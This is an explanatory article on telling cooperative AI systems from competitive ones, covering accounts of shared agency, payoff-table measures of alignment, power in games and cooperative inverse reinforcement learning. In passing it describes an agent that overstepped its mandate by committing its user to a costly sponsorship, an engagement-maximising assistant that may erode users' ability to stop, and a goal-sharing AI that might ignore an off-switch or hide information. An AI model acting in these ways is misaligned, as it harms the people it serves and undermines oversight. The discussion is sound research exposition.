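# Telling AI systems that cooperate with humans from AI systems that compete with them

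## What does it mean for an AI to work with people or against them?

In the everyday sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) system works with people when it helps them get what they want, and against them when it stands in their way. The contrast applies wherever machines and people share a task or a resource, as with chess programs, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents that book travel and negotiate prices for someone. A research field called cooperative AI studies the first kind of behaviour. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, described the field's aim as helping individuals, human or machine, to find ways to improve their joint welfare. They also asked for a narrow, technical scope, because otherwise "cooperative" would be hard to distinguish from related terms of praise such as "aligned", "trustworthy" and "beneficial".

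Whether an AI system counts as cooperative depends on whether one looks at the outcome for the human, the system's behavior, its goal, or its reason for helping. A good human colleague is usually cooperative in all four respects, which is probably why ordinary speech uses one word for them, but an AI system can easily be cooperative in some and not in others.

### Four readings of "cooperates"

On the outcome reading, a system cooperates if the human ends up better off. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis use the word nearly this way, for engaging with others in a mutually beneficial activity, a definition that the philosophy lecture *Joint Action* sets beside several rivals. (Theirs needs a benefit on both sides, which is awkward for a machine that may have no welfare to improve.)

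The conduct reading judges a system by its behaviour, such as whether it helps, shares information and keeps agreements. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) uses "cooperation" in this sense, for actions that support joint or collective outcomes. The biologist Martin Nowak's definition of a cooperator, someone who accepts a loss so that another individual benefits, also fits this reading.

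If cooperation is defined by objectives, a system cooperates when its goal matches the human's. Dafoe and colleagues say that a person and a well-aligned assistant have purely common interests.

The motive reading depends on why the system helps. Cooperation is instrumental if the agent cooperates because doing so serves its own further goals, and other-regarding if the agent cooperates because it gives weight to the other party's good for its own sake. Using this distinction doesn't require settling whether machines have motives in the full human sense. One can ask whether the system would keep helping if helping stopped serving its other goals.

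How cooperative a system seems to the person working with it is a separate question. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents a questionnaire scale for "perceived cooperativity". The scale covers both a partner's perceived capability and its cooperative practice, so a teammate could presumably raise its score just by being good at the job. It helps to distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do), because the system people fear is a very capable one with a bad propensity.

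### Three awkward cases

A chess program may beat its pupil in order to teach, a purchasing agent may bargain hard for its owner, and a developer may tune a pleasant, useful assistant to maximise the time people spend with it.

| Reading | Chess tutor, towards its pupil | Purchasing agent, towards the seller | Time-maximising assistant, towards its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cooperates, if the pupil improves | Usually cooperates: the seller could have refused the deal | Depends on what the hours displaced |
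| Conduct | Opposes the pupil in the game, helps in the lesson | Mixed: keeps the contract, hides its owner's price limit | Cooperates |
| Objective | Opposed in the game, shared over the course | Partly opposed | Shared only while more time is also better for the user |
| Motive | To teach | To benefit its owner | To gain time, with help as the means |

Whether the chess tutor cooperates with its pupil depends mostly on which activity we are judging, the game or the lesson. Within the game, every good move for the program is bad for the pupil, but a tutor that "cooperated" by giving away its queen would teach badly. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, counts chess and boxing between people as joint intentional actions, things two people do together on purpose, but not as cooperative ones, because they involve competition. In *Cooperation*, the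 philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr describes contestants in a singing competition who perform a duet while the judges mark each of them separately, so they cooperate in the song while competing for the prize.

Whether the purchasing agent works with or against people depends on which person is meant. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the owner. The seller is the counterparty, the other side of the interaction. The agent cooperates with its principal on every reading (leaving aside cases where several principals disagree), and it partly cooperates with the seller. If the seller understood the terms and was free to walk away, the deal presumably leaves both sides better off, though a buyer who bargained less hard would have left the seller happier.

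An AI agent can try to do what its principal asked and still produce a bad outcome for them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent worked on this all night while he slept, negotiating with a Swiss businessman and agreeing to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

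The assistant is the hardest of the three cases. It behaves well, and its objective of keeping users talking overlaps with their good for quite a while, because people stop using a useless assistant. The overlap ends when the best answer would end the conversation. Suppose, though, that the user is still better off with the assistant than without it. On the outcome reading, that would make the assistant cooperative. Salomone-Sehr gives a reason to resist this conclusion: exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed, but nobody would call the exploitation cooperative. On this account, people cooperate if and only if their activities interlock in the service of a common purpose and nobody undermines anyone else's agency, for instance by coercing or exploiting them. Applied to the assistant, the test is how it keeps users talking. It might do so by being good company or by wearing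 down their ability to stop, and a log of minutes spent couldn't be used to tell which.

### Coordination mistaken for cooperation

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, or groups of interacting programs, have used "cooperation" for decades without agreeing on any one of these readings. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) collects the definitions. One early line of work defines cooperation by conduct, so agents cooperate when they share what they have experienced or learned. Another defines it by objective and calls agents "fully cooperative" when they have the same utility function. A third treats cooperation as coordination among agents that are not antagonists, and also counts negotiation between self-interested agents as a type of coordination.

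Nandi and Eliott use Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's definition of coordination, which is managing the interdependencies between activities in pursuit of a goal. Coordination in this sense doesn't require goodwill. Nandi and Eliott give the example of robots that harvest the same field without colliding. Each robot may be following a fixed path that somebody laid out to avoid overlap, without adjusting to the others at all, yet an onlooker would say they cooperate. Two researchers could therefore watch the same testbed and disagree about whether to classify it as cooperation. Engineers face a similar question with self-driving cars at a four-way stop. They have to decide whether the cars should only apply the right-of-way rules or also have a mechanism for yielding to one another as the situation demands.

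They worry that because "cooperative" sounds moral, people who hear it applied to programs that maximise a shared score may assume the programs mean well and trust them accordingly. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual. It has no experiment in which the label misled anybody and no count of how often it does, and it deliberately proposes no definitions of its own. Its side-by-side comparison of existing definitions does show that a result about "cooperative agents" in one paper may not apply to "cooperative agents" in another.

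### Bratman on shared cooperative activity

In *Shared Cooperative Activity*, first published in 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what must be added to coordination to make it cooperation. He points out that two people might paint a house together without acting cooperatively (Bratman, 1999, reprint). Perhaps neither knows what the other is doing, or each knows and does not care.

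Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) lists the missing ingredients: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Two people singing a duet are mutually responsive when each tries to adjust to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. They are committed to the joint activity when each intends that they sing the duet, and that they do so through plans that fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people painting a house. If one plans to paint it green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, they do not yet share an intention to paint the house. Happening to choose the same colour would not be enough either, because they must also be disposed to resolve a clash if one arises.

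Mutual support is readiness to help the other do their part. Hoffman notes that Bratman softened this condition to a commitment to help in at least some circumstance where cooperation calls for it. Bratman also required that all of this be common knowledge between the partners, and that the joint activity be describable without presupposing cooperation, since the account would otherwise be circular.

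*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022), a later restatement, argues that people who act together help each other because of what each of them intends. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly respond to one another, but they are not walking together. Suppose instead that two people each intend that they travel to Boston together, by way of both their intentions. This condition rules out one of them forcing the other to go, for example in the boot of a car. Other things equal, each person's intention persists if and only if the other's does. If one traveller cannot manage the luggage, the other is under rational pressure to help, because his own intention includes his companion taking part. Refusing would be a kind of incoherence, like intending to fly and not buying a ticket.

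That derivation doesn't depend on kindness. Bratman lets the partners have quite different reasons for the trip, and says that admirers of Ayn Rand who deny owing each other anything could still play in a string quartet. His account makes substantial demands on the partners' conduct and requires a shared goal, at least while the activity lasts, but it places almost no limits on their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an activity may not count as shared if one participant joins only to gain control over the other, and the time-maximising assistant is close to that case.

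Yao applies Bratman's conditions to software agents to help decide who is liable when the agents cause harm, and finds that they imitate many of the conditions. They adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange. But Yao argues that they form no intention that "we" do something, have no normative commitments and don't share in common knowledge, so users get a "functional illusion" of a partner.

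Yao asserts the negative half of this without testing it, and Bratman's restatement leaves more room for cooperation than that verdict suggests. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and says he need not show that they are necessary, so a system that fails them might be cooperating in some other way. He also allows the more complicated intentions to be tacit, present only as dispositions to track the partner's role and respond to it. He was writing about human minds, but if such dispositions are enough, we can partly answer the question about an AI by observing how it behaves.

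Responsiveness, then, is the easiest part to build and to see. Commitment to the joint activity shows when plans change or obstacles appear. The Davos agent failed at this point because it chose the sponsorship as a means without asking Heyneman whether it fitted his own plans. An agent would show mutual support by helping beyond its assigned part solely so that the human could do theirs. Support may also fail to be mutual on the human side. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* observes that people may see an artificial partner as less entitled to a fair return, and cites a finding that disclosing a bot's identity made it less able to elicit cooperation, even though it behaved cooperatively.

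On Salomone-Sehr's view, cooperation does not require shared intention. Workers on an assembly line cooperate by filling their roles, even if they neither know nor care about the firm's aims. Guards and prisoners of war might share an intention to build a bridge, but their work would not be cooperative because the prisoners are coerced. A machine could meet this standard with a much simpler mind than Bratman's view requires, but how it treats the people it deals with would matter more. The standard is also broad enough to include commuters who dodge one another in a subway station, which Bratman would consider only strategic interaction.

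### Indifference

House painters who neither know nor care about each other are neither cooperating nor competing. An AI could relate to people in the same way, and it would be harmless as long as there was enough of everything. Teaching material from Imperial College London on multi-agent systems describes agents with compatible goals and sufficient resources and skills as independent of one another. When resources run short, they obstruct one another, even though none of them needs anything from the rest. Air traffic is the standard example, because planes share limited airspace even though no pilot wishes the others harm.

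A system might run a factory at the lowest possible cost, with nothing in its objective about the town downstream, and take the water the town drinks. It gains nothing from anyone's thirst and would take the water even if the town were empty. It is not hostile on the motive reading, but on the outcome reading it works against people as surely as an enemy would, and checking it for ill will would find none. The philosophical accounts also cover such indifference. In what Blomberg calls brute coercion, an agent either means to bypass another's intentions or does not care whether it does, and both are incompatible with cooperating.

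### Payoffs, games and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the objective reading precise. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own standards. The factory system's payoff, for example, counts costs but not effects on the townspeople. A game specifies the parties, each party's options, and the payoffs for every combination of choices. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination from which no party could gain by changing only its own choice.

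In a common-interest game, every party gets the same payoff from each outcome. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one party's gain is always the other's equal loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum unit *Mixed Motive Settings* classifies virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those within families and sports teams. Researchers have several competing measures of how closely two sets of payoffs agree.

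Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, two of the three can typically gain by teaming up, if only against the third. AI research has nevertheless put a lot of effort into studying pure conflict. Its celebrated programs played chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. By a rough keyword count, around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. One likely reason is that a two-player zero-sum game has a solution that a computer can find efficiently and that guarantees a player a minimum result against any opponent. However, a program learning to play such a game has no opportunity to learn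 to cooperate.

The mixed-motive game that researchers use most often is the prisoner's dilemma. Nowak's definition of a cooperator is enough to build one. Two players, A and B, each decide whether to pay a cost of 1 to give the other a benefit of 3. Paying is "cooperating" and declining is "defecting". If both pay, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. If only one pays, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. If neither pays, both get 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

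| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, A does better by defecting, because it keeps the 1 it would have given up by cooperating, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each instead of 0. Situations where individually profitable choices leave the group worse off are called social dilemmas, and they can involve any number of parties.

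In this table, "cooperate" is the name of a move. Nandi and Eliott observe that researchers describe even rule-based agents as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma if their behaviour fits the cooperative payoff. A one-line program that always cooperates earns 2 against a copy of itself and −1 against a defector, but it has no goal and no reason for choosing that move.

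## Can a payoff table show whether two parties cooperate or compete?

A payoff table shows whether two parties cooperate or compete in common-interest games, where neither can gain by hurting the other, and in zero-sum games, where one party's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, and game theorists have no agreed measure of how far the parties' interests coincide in them.

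In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, asked, as an open question, what one needs to know besides a two-by-two payoff table, such as the prisoner's dilemma, to put a number on how aligned the players are. He wanted common-interest games to score highest and constant-sum games, where the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome (zero in zero-sum games), to score lowest. The score for one player's alignment with the other should be able to differ from the score for the reverse, because one might always cooperate while the other always defects. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them should not change the score, since a payoff scale is about as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

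The proposed measures give conflicting results even for the dilemma in the previous section, where each player can give up 1 so that the other gains 3.

### The shared part and the contested part

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split every two-player game into a common-interest game and a zero-sum game that add up to it. If an outcome gives A the payoff a and B the payoff b, the common-interest part gives both players half the sum, (a + b)/2. The zero-sum part gives A half the difference, (a − b)/2, and gives B the same amount with the opposite sign. Each game has only one such split. For the dilemma, the split looks like this, with A's payoff first:

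| Outcome | Dilemma | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cooperates | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player who switches from defecting to cooperating gains 1 in the common-interest part and loses 2 in the zero-sum part, whatever the other player does. This net loss of 1 makes the game a dilemma.

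Kalai and Kalai then combine the parts into a single pair of payoffs, the game's "value". They assume that the players pick the best outcome together in the common-interest part, and that each plays as well as it can against the other in the zero-sum part. The value is the sum of the two results. In the dilemma, the common-interest part gives each player 2, and the zero-sum part, in which both defect, gives each player 0. So the value is 2 for each player, the same as they would get from mutual cooperation.

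Their own example is less symmetrical. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and Vendor 2 makes $1. Acting independently, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If Vendor 2 went to the airport instead, they would earn $680 together, but Vendor 2's share would drop to $80. The common-interest part of that outcome is worth $340 to each. In the zero-sum part, Vendor 1 can guarantee itself $100 at Vendor 2's expense. The value is therefore $440 for Vendor 1 and $240 for Vendor 2, which they can reach if Vendor 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays Vendor 2 $160.

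*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes the value as an equal split of the largest joint total, adjusted by a transfer from the strategically weaker player to the stronger. It also works through an example that amounts to half of our dilemma, in which only one player has a choice: whether to give up $1 so that the other gets $3. The value is $1 each, which the players reach if the first gives up the $1 and the second pays $2 in return.

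This value is useful to an arbitrator, but it doesn't show whether the parties cooperate. It applies only when they can make binding agreements and side payments. Without these, two self-interested players in the dilemma still defect and get nothing.

The sizes of the two parts can't be read on their own as amounts of cooperation and competition, because they depend on the units used for each party's payoffs. Suppose two drivers, A and B, each choose a side of the road and get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. This is a pure common-interest game, so its zero-sum part is 0 everywhere. Multiplying B's payoffs by ten doesn't change what either driver wants. But when the drivers match, A now gets 1 and B gets 10, so the common-interest part is 5.5 each and the zero-sum part is −4.5 for A and +4.5 for B.

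Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by measuring payoffs in dollars and assuming risk-neutral players. Their derivation of the value depends on this choice, because one of its five axioms requires that a player whose payoff is larger than the other's in every cell of the table also have the larger value. That comparison makes sense only if a unit of A's payoff is worth the same as a unit of B's.

The dilemma has the same problem. If we multiply B's payoffs by ten, the largest joint total comes from A cooperating while B defects, which gives −1 and 30, rather than from mutual cooperation. The value is then 14.5 each, with B paying A 15.5 afterwards. This is sound advice if B really gets $30 out of A's $1, but bad advice if somebody has only changed the scale on which they record B's payoffs. A person and an AI system have no obvious common unit like the dollar, since the programmer chooses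 the scale of the program's objective.

### Correlation of payoffs

Correlation, the usual statistical measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together, runs from −1 to +1. It doesn't depend on units, so multiplying one player's payoffs by ten leaves it unchanged. Over the four outcomes of the dilemma, A's payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0, and B's are 2, 3, −1 and 0. Both average 1. The products of A's and B's deviations from that average in each outcome add up to 1 − 4 − 4 + 1 = −6. Each player's squared deviations add up to 10, so the correlation is −6/10, or −0.6.

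When both players' payoffs have the same variance, as they do here, the correlation can also be calculated from the variances of the two parts described above. In the dilemma, the common-interest part has a variance of 0.5 and the zero-sum part has a variance of 2, so the correlation is (0.5 − 2)/(0.5 + 2), which is again −0.6.

So the dilemma is closer to pure conflict than to pure common interest. Turner had already considered this measure and thought it had some merit, but he had three objections. The measure is symmetric between the players, ignores how they choose, and gives every outcome equal weight, including those no sensible player would bring about.

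The last objection can matter a great deal. Suppose each driver can also park and give the other driver 10. (If both do it, the gifts cancel out.) Neither would choose this, because they would lose 10 by it and nothing by the alternatives. But the extra outcomes lower the correlation from +1 to about −0.99, while two self-interested drivers still choose a side of the road as before. One could reply that the drivers do have opposed interests in the 10 and that the option merely adds this to the table, but it would still be odd to call them near-perfect enemies.

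The dilemma also shows a worse defect, which does not depend on silly options. If each player can instead give up 3 to give the other 1, mutual cooperation leaves each with −2, so neither has any reason to want it. The correlation of payoffs is still −0.6, the same as in the original game, where mutual cooperation would leave both players better off.

### Scoring the choice instead of the game

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered Turner's question by scoring what B does. Hold A's choice fixed. Among the options open to B, find the one that is worst for A and the one that is best for A, and see where B's actual choice falls between them:

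score of B towards A = (A's expected payoff − worst B could do for A) / (best B could do for A − worst B could do for A)

In the dilemma, if A cooperates, A gets 2 when B cooperates and −1 when B defects. B's cooperation therefore scores (2 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1, and B's defection scores 0. If A defects, A gets 3 when B cooperates and 0 when B defects, so the scores are again 1 and 0. A player who cooperates with probability 0.7 scores 0.7.

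This meets Turner's requirements on scale and direction. Rescaling A's payoffs multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, and B's payoffs don't appear in it, so rescaling either party's payoffs leaves the score unchanged. The score can also differ by direction, since if A always cooperates while B always defects, A scores 1 towards B and B scores 0 towards A. Turner considered his question solved.

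The formula gives the extremes he wanted only with an added assumption about how B chooses. If B always picks what is best for itself, it scores 1 in a common-interest game and 0 in a zero-sum game. It also scores 0 in the dilemma, even though both players could gain from working together. Without that assumption, a selfless B could score 1 even in a zero-sum game by losing on purpose. Kosoy's formula thus separates how the players' interests relate from what one player does about it, which the table combines.

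The score is undefined when B has no influence on A's payoff, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Turner suggested setting it to 1, reasoning that B cannot act against A. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined, since one could equally well call such a B perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed. The problem also arises in less trivial games, such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the equilibrium each shows heads half the time, so neither can change the other's expected payoff by playing differently. To fix this, Kosoy had B choose after seeing A's choice, and B's winning reply then scores 0.

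Another participant in the discussion objected that the formula rates the wrong kind of thing. An outcome can be good or bad for A, but alignment is a property of agents or of incentives. When people ask whether an AI system is aligned with them, they want to know how it would tend to act over a wide range of situations, and a score for one move doesn't tell them. One could treat the system's whole program as a single "choice" and score that. But then a high score means only that the system's behaviour is good for A overall, which is what everybody wanted before they had a formula. This objection seems right to me as far as it goes,

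 though a score for single moves is still useful to someone who can collect many of them.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond a single move. It defines misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population hold incompatible goals in a given problem area. A large population split evenly between two incompatible goals scores about one half, and one split evenly among three scores about two thirds. Two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. However, the model takes the probability that any two goals conflict as an input. With only two agents and one problem area, the score equals that input, so somebody has to decide beforehand how far A's goal conflicts with B's, which is what Turner was asking.

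The longest dispute in the discussion of Turner's question was over what the payoffs mean. Several participants held that a payoff is by definition what a player tries to maximise. If B gives up its own payoff to help A, they argued, then the table has the wrong payoffs for B, and the players were never in that game. Turner replied that a payoff can measure how good an outcome is for a player without assuming that the player pursues it well, or at all. His usage allows for a player who makes a real sacrifice, whereas on his critics' usage a generous player in the dilemma has different payoffs from a selfish one, because the payoffs already include the generosity.

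Another proposal from the same discussion accounts for the sacrifice by measuring how much of its own payoff a player would give up for each point the other gains. In the dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so a player who cooperates only for the sake of the other's payoff must value each of the other's points at least a third as much as one of its own. This is an attractive way to describe a cooperative disposition, but it compares A's points with B's, so it has the same problem of units.

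### Three games with the same incentives

All these measures start from a completed payoff table. An observer of a real system usually sees only its choices and must infer the payoffs from them. Even with perfect data, there is a limit to what can be inferred.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player would gain or lose the same amount in both by switching from one option to another while the others' choices stay fixed. Adding to a player's payoff any amount that depends only on the others' choices produces an equivalent game. The player has no control over that amount, so its incentives don't change.

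In the dilemma, a player always gains 1 by switching from cooperating to defecting. The same is true in a common-interest game where both players lose 1 for each player who cooperates. It is also true in a zero-sum game where a lone cooperator loses 1 to a lone defector and both players get 0 otherwise.

| | Dilemma | Common-interest game | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
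| Only A cooperates | −1, 3 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Only B cooperates | 3, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Own gain from defecting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of cooperating on the other player | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation of payoffs | −0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Kosoy's score for defecting | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The move labeled "cooperate" can be pictured as a lever that lowers the player's own payoff by 1 when pulled. Pulling it raises the other player's payoff by 3 in the dilemma, lowers it by 1 in the common-interest game, and raises it by 1 in the zero-sum game. A self-interested player never pulls the lever in any of these games. Not pulling it withholds a large benefit from the other player in the dilemma, is perfect teamwork in the common-interest game, and is competent rivalry in the zero-sum game. A log of the player's choices would be the same in all three games, however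 long it was.

So a self-interested player's choices show only its own incentives. To learn how its acts affect others, an observer has to find out what the lever does. This conclusion depends on the assumption of self-interest, because a player who weighed both payoffs equally would pull the lever in the dilemma, leave it alone in the common-interest game, and have no preference in the zero-sum game.

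*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) reaches a related conclusion by representing a game as a network. Each outcome is a point, and an arrow between two points shows how much a player would gain by changing its choice. The paper splits the game into a potential part, which behaves like a common-interest game, a harmonic part, which captures conflict, and a nonstrategic part, which does not affect the arrows. The nonstrategic part does not change which outcomes are equilibria, but it strongly affects how good they are for the players. In the dilemma, this part of A's payoff is 2.5 if B cooperates and −0.5 if B defects, while A's own choice moves its payoff only half a point up or down from there. Changing only the nonstrategic part turns the dilemma into the common-interest game in the table, and mutual defection, which was worse for both players than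 mutual cooperation, becomes the best outcome available.

One can make such changes to any game, so incentives alone never determine how one player's actions affect another. But not every game can be changed into both a game of pure common interest and a game of pure conflict. This dilemma can, because a player's gain from defecting doesn't depend on what the other player does. Each payoff is the player's own cost plus a gift from the other player, and one can replace the gift with anything. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that two-player games equivalent to both kinds almost always have a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the other player does.

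They list the prisoner's dilemma as an example, though not every version qualifies. In a common textbook version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. A common-interest game can reproduce those incentives, but no two-player zero-sum game can.

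The two drivers show why. Suppose a zero-sum game gave them the same incentives to match, and both start on the left. A moves to the right and loses 1, so B must gain 1. B follows and gains another 1 by matching. A then moves back to the left and loses 1, so B gains 1 again, and B follows and gains 1 more. Both drivers are back where they started, but B's payoff has gone up by 4, which is impossible. Conversely, no game with a shared payoff can reproduce the incentives of matching pennies. Some player can always gain by switching, so the shared payoff would have to keep rising as the players cycled through the same four outcomes.

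Adding a third party changes the result. If we add a bystander who has no influence on the drivers and loses 2 whenever they match, the three payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, but nobody's incentives change. The drivers coordinate as well as before, at the bystander's expense, and nobody's choices reveal the bystander's loss. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use the same method for three competing firms. The town downstream of the cost-cutting factory in the previous section is in much the same position as the bystander.

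The same method works when a player doesn't know whether its partner shares or opposes its interests. Hwang and Rey-Bellet treat each possible kind of partner as a separate player, only one of whom is actually present. Every such game, written out with the extra players, is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

### Power and the rarity of pure conflict

Turner's interest in measuring alignment came partly from asking whether one side's gain in power must be the other's loss when people and AI systems have different goals. Stavrianos proved that a version of this holds for constant-sum games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), a project Turner supervised.

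A player's power, in this sense, is the best payoff it could get given what the other players are actually doing, averaged over the goals it might have. By the theorem, the sum of all players' power in a constant-sum game is never less than the game's fixed total, and equals it if and only if the players are at an equilibrium. For example, two beginners at chess may play so badly that each could beat the other with the right moves. Both then have the power to win, although only one of them can. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes, and their combined power shrinks towards the fixed total. Once it reaches that total, one player can gain power only if another loses it.

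The zero-sum game in the table above is an example. If both players cooperate, each could get 1 by defecting, so their combined power is 2. If both defect, neither can get more than 0, so their combined power is 0, the game's total payoff.

One reader found the theorem obvious because playing well in a zero-sum game leaves less for the other players. Turner replied that he had first expected the sum of the players' power to be constant however they played, and that the proof surprised him. The reader partly changed his mind when he saw that a single mistake could increase several players' power.

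The result does not hold in the dilemma. When both players defect, neither has any power in this sense. When both cooperate, each could get 3, so their combined power is 6. Cooperation leaves both players with more power, and part of that power is the ability to betray the other.

Stavrianos suspected that common-interest games lie at the opposite end of a spectrum, where the players' combined power is as high as it can be. This is true only under some condition on how they play. Suppose two people each get 2 if they meet at the station, 1 if they meet at the café and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the café, neither can get more than 1 by changing plans alone, even though their interests are identical.

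The scarcity of power is a hypothesis for games between the extremes. Turner later added a warning to Stavrianos's article, which treats reward functions, the numerical scores that developers use in training, as specifying an agent's goals. Turner now considers this a mistake, because reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A payoff table based on a system's training reward may therefore misrepresent the system's goals.

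The theorem also applies only to games of pure conflict, which are a small fraction of the possible games. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but their count of possible tables doesn't show how often people and machines face each one.

They add that two players can have a common interest even when they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose three outcomes give A payoffs of 10, 9 and 0, and give B payoffs of 0, 5 and 6, so that their rankings are exactly reversed. If A can give up 2 so that B gains 2, the middle outcome becomes 7 for each, and both prefer it to the third outcome, which was originally B's favorite.

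## Is an AI that is given the human's own goal bound to cooperate?

If we define cooperation by an AI's objective, an AI that shares the human's payoff counts as cooperative. But it can still ignore an off-switch or hide information from the person it is helping, either because its copy of the goal contains a mistake or because doing so is best for that person.

### How an assistance game works

Most research on this question uses the assistance game, a model in which an AI shares the human's payoff but must learn what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the version that later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goal from their behaviour. Used alone, it could lead a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning to want coffee for itself, which would not help the person.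 In the assistance game, the AI's objective is the human's payoff, so the robot would learn to want the person to have coffee.

The basic model has one human (with several, there is more than one payoff to share). Play goes like this:

1. Chance draws a starting situation and the human's preferences, written θ, from a probability distribution that both players know.
2. The human observes θ. The AI does not.
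3. Both players see the current situation, and each chooses an action.
4. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ. Each sees what the other did.
5. The situation changes, and the players choose again.

After each human action, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For every possible θ, it multiplies the previous probability by the chance that a human with those preferences would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the AI can play optimally using only these probabilities and the current situation, without the rest of the history.

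In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely at the start and that the true value is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that assumes the human simply chose the more valuable pair learns only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the first two items, and the robot's output is worth 3.2 more. The human in this model isn't programmed to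 teach, but teaching raises the human's payoff because both players get the same one.

The example also shows that players who share a payoff still have to coordinate. If the human chooses one of each, the AI should infer that the human is exactly indifferent between the two if working alone, but only roughly indifferent if teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that what the AI should infer from one action depends on what the human would have done under every other goal. The optimal solutions in the 2016 paper assume that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand.

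Finding good strategies is also hard computationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preferences can change from round to round and both players learn as they go. Its algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This worst-case limit applies even though the players have no conflict of interest.

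In the model, both players receive the human's payoff by definition. In a real system, somebody has to supply a list of possible goals, starting probabilities for them, and an account of how people with each goal behave. Any of these may be wrong, so the practical question is whether a given system is playing an assistance game at all.

### The off-switch game

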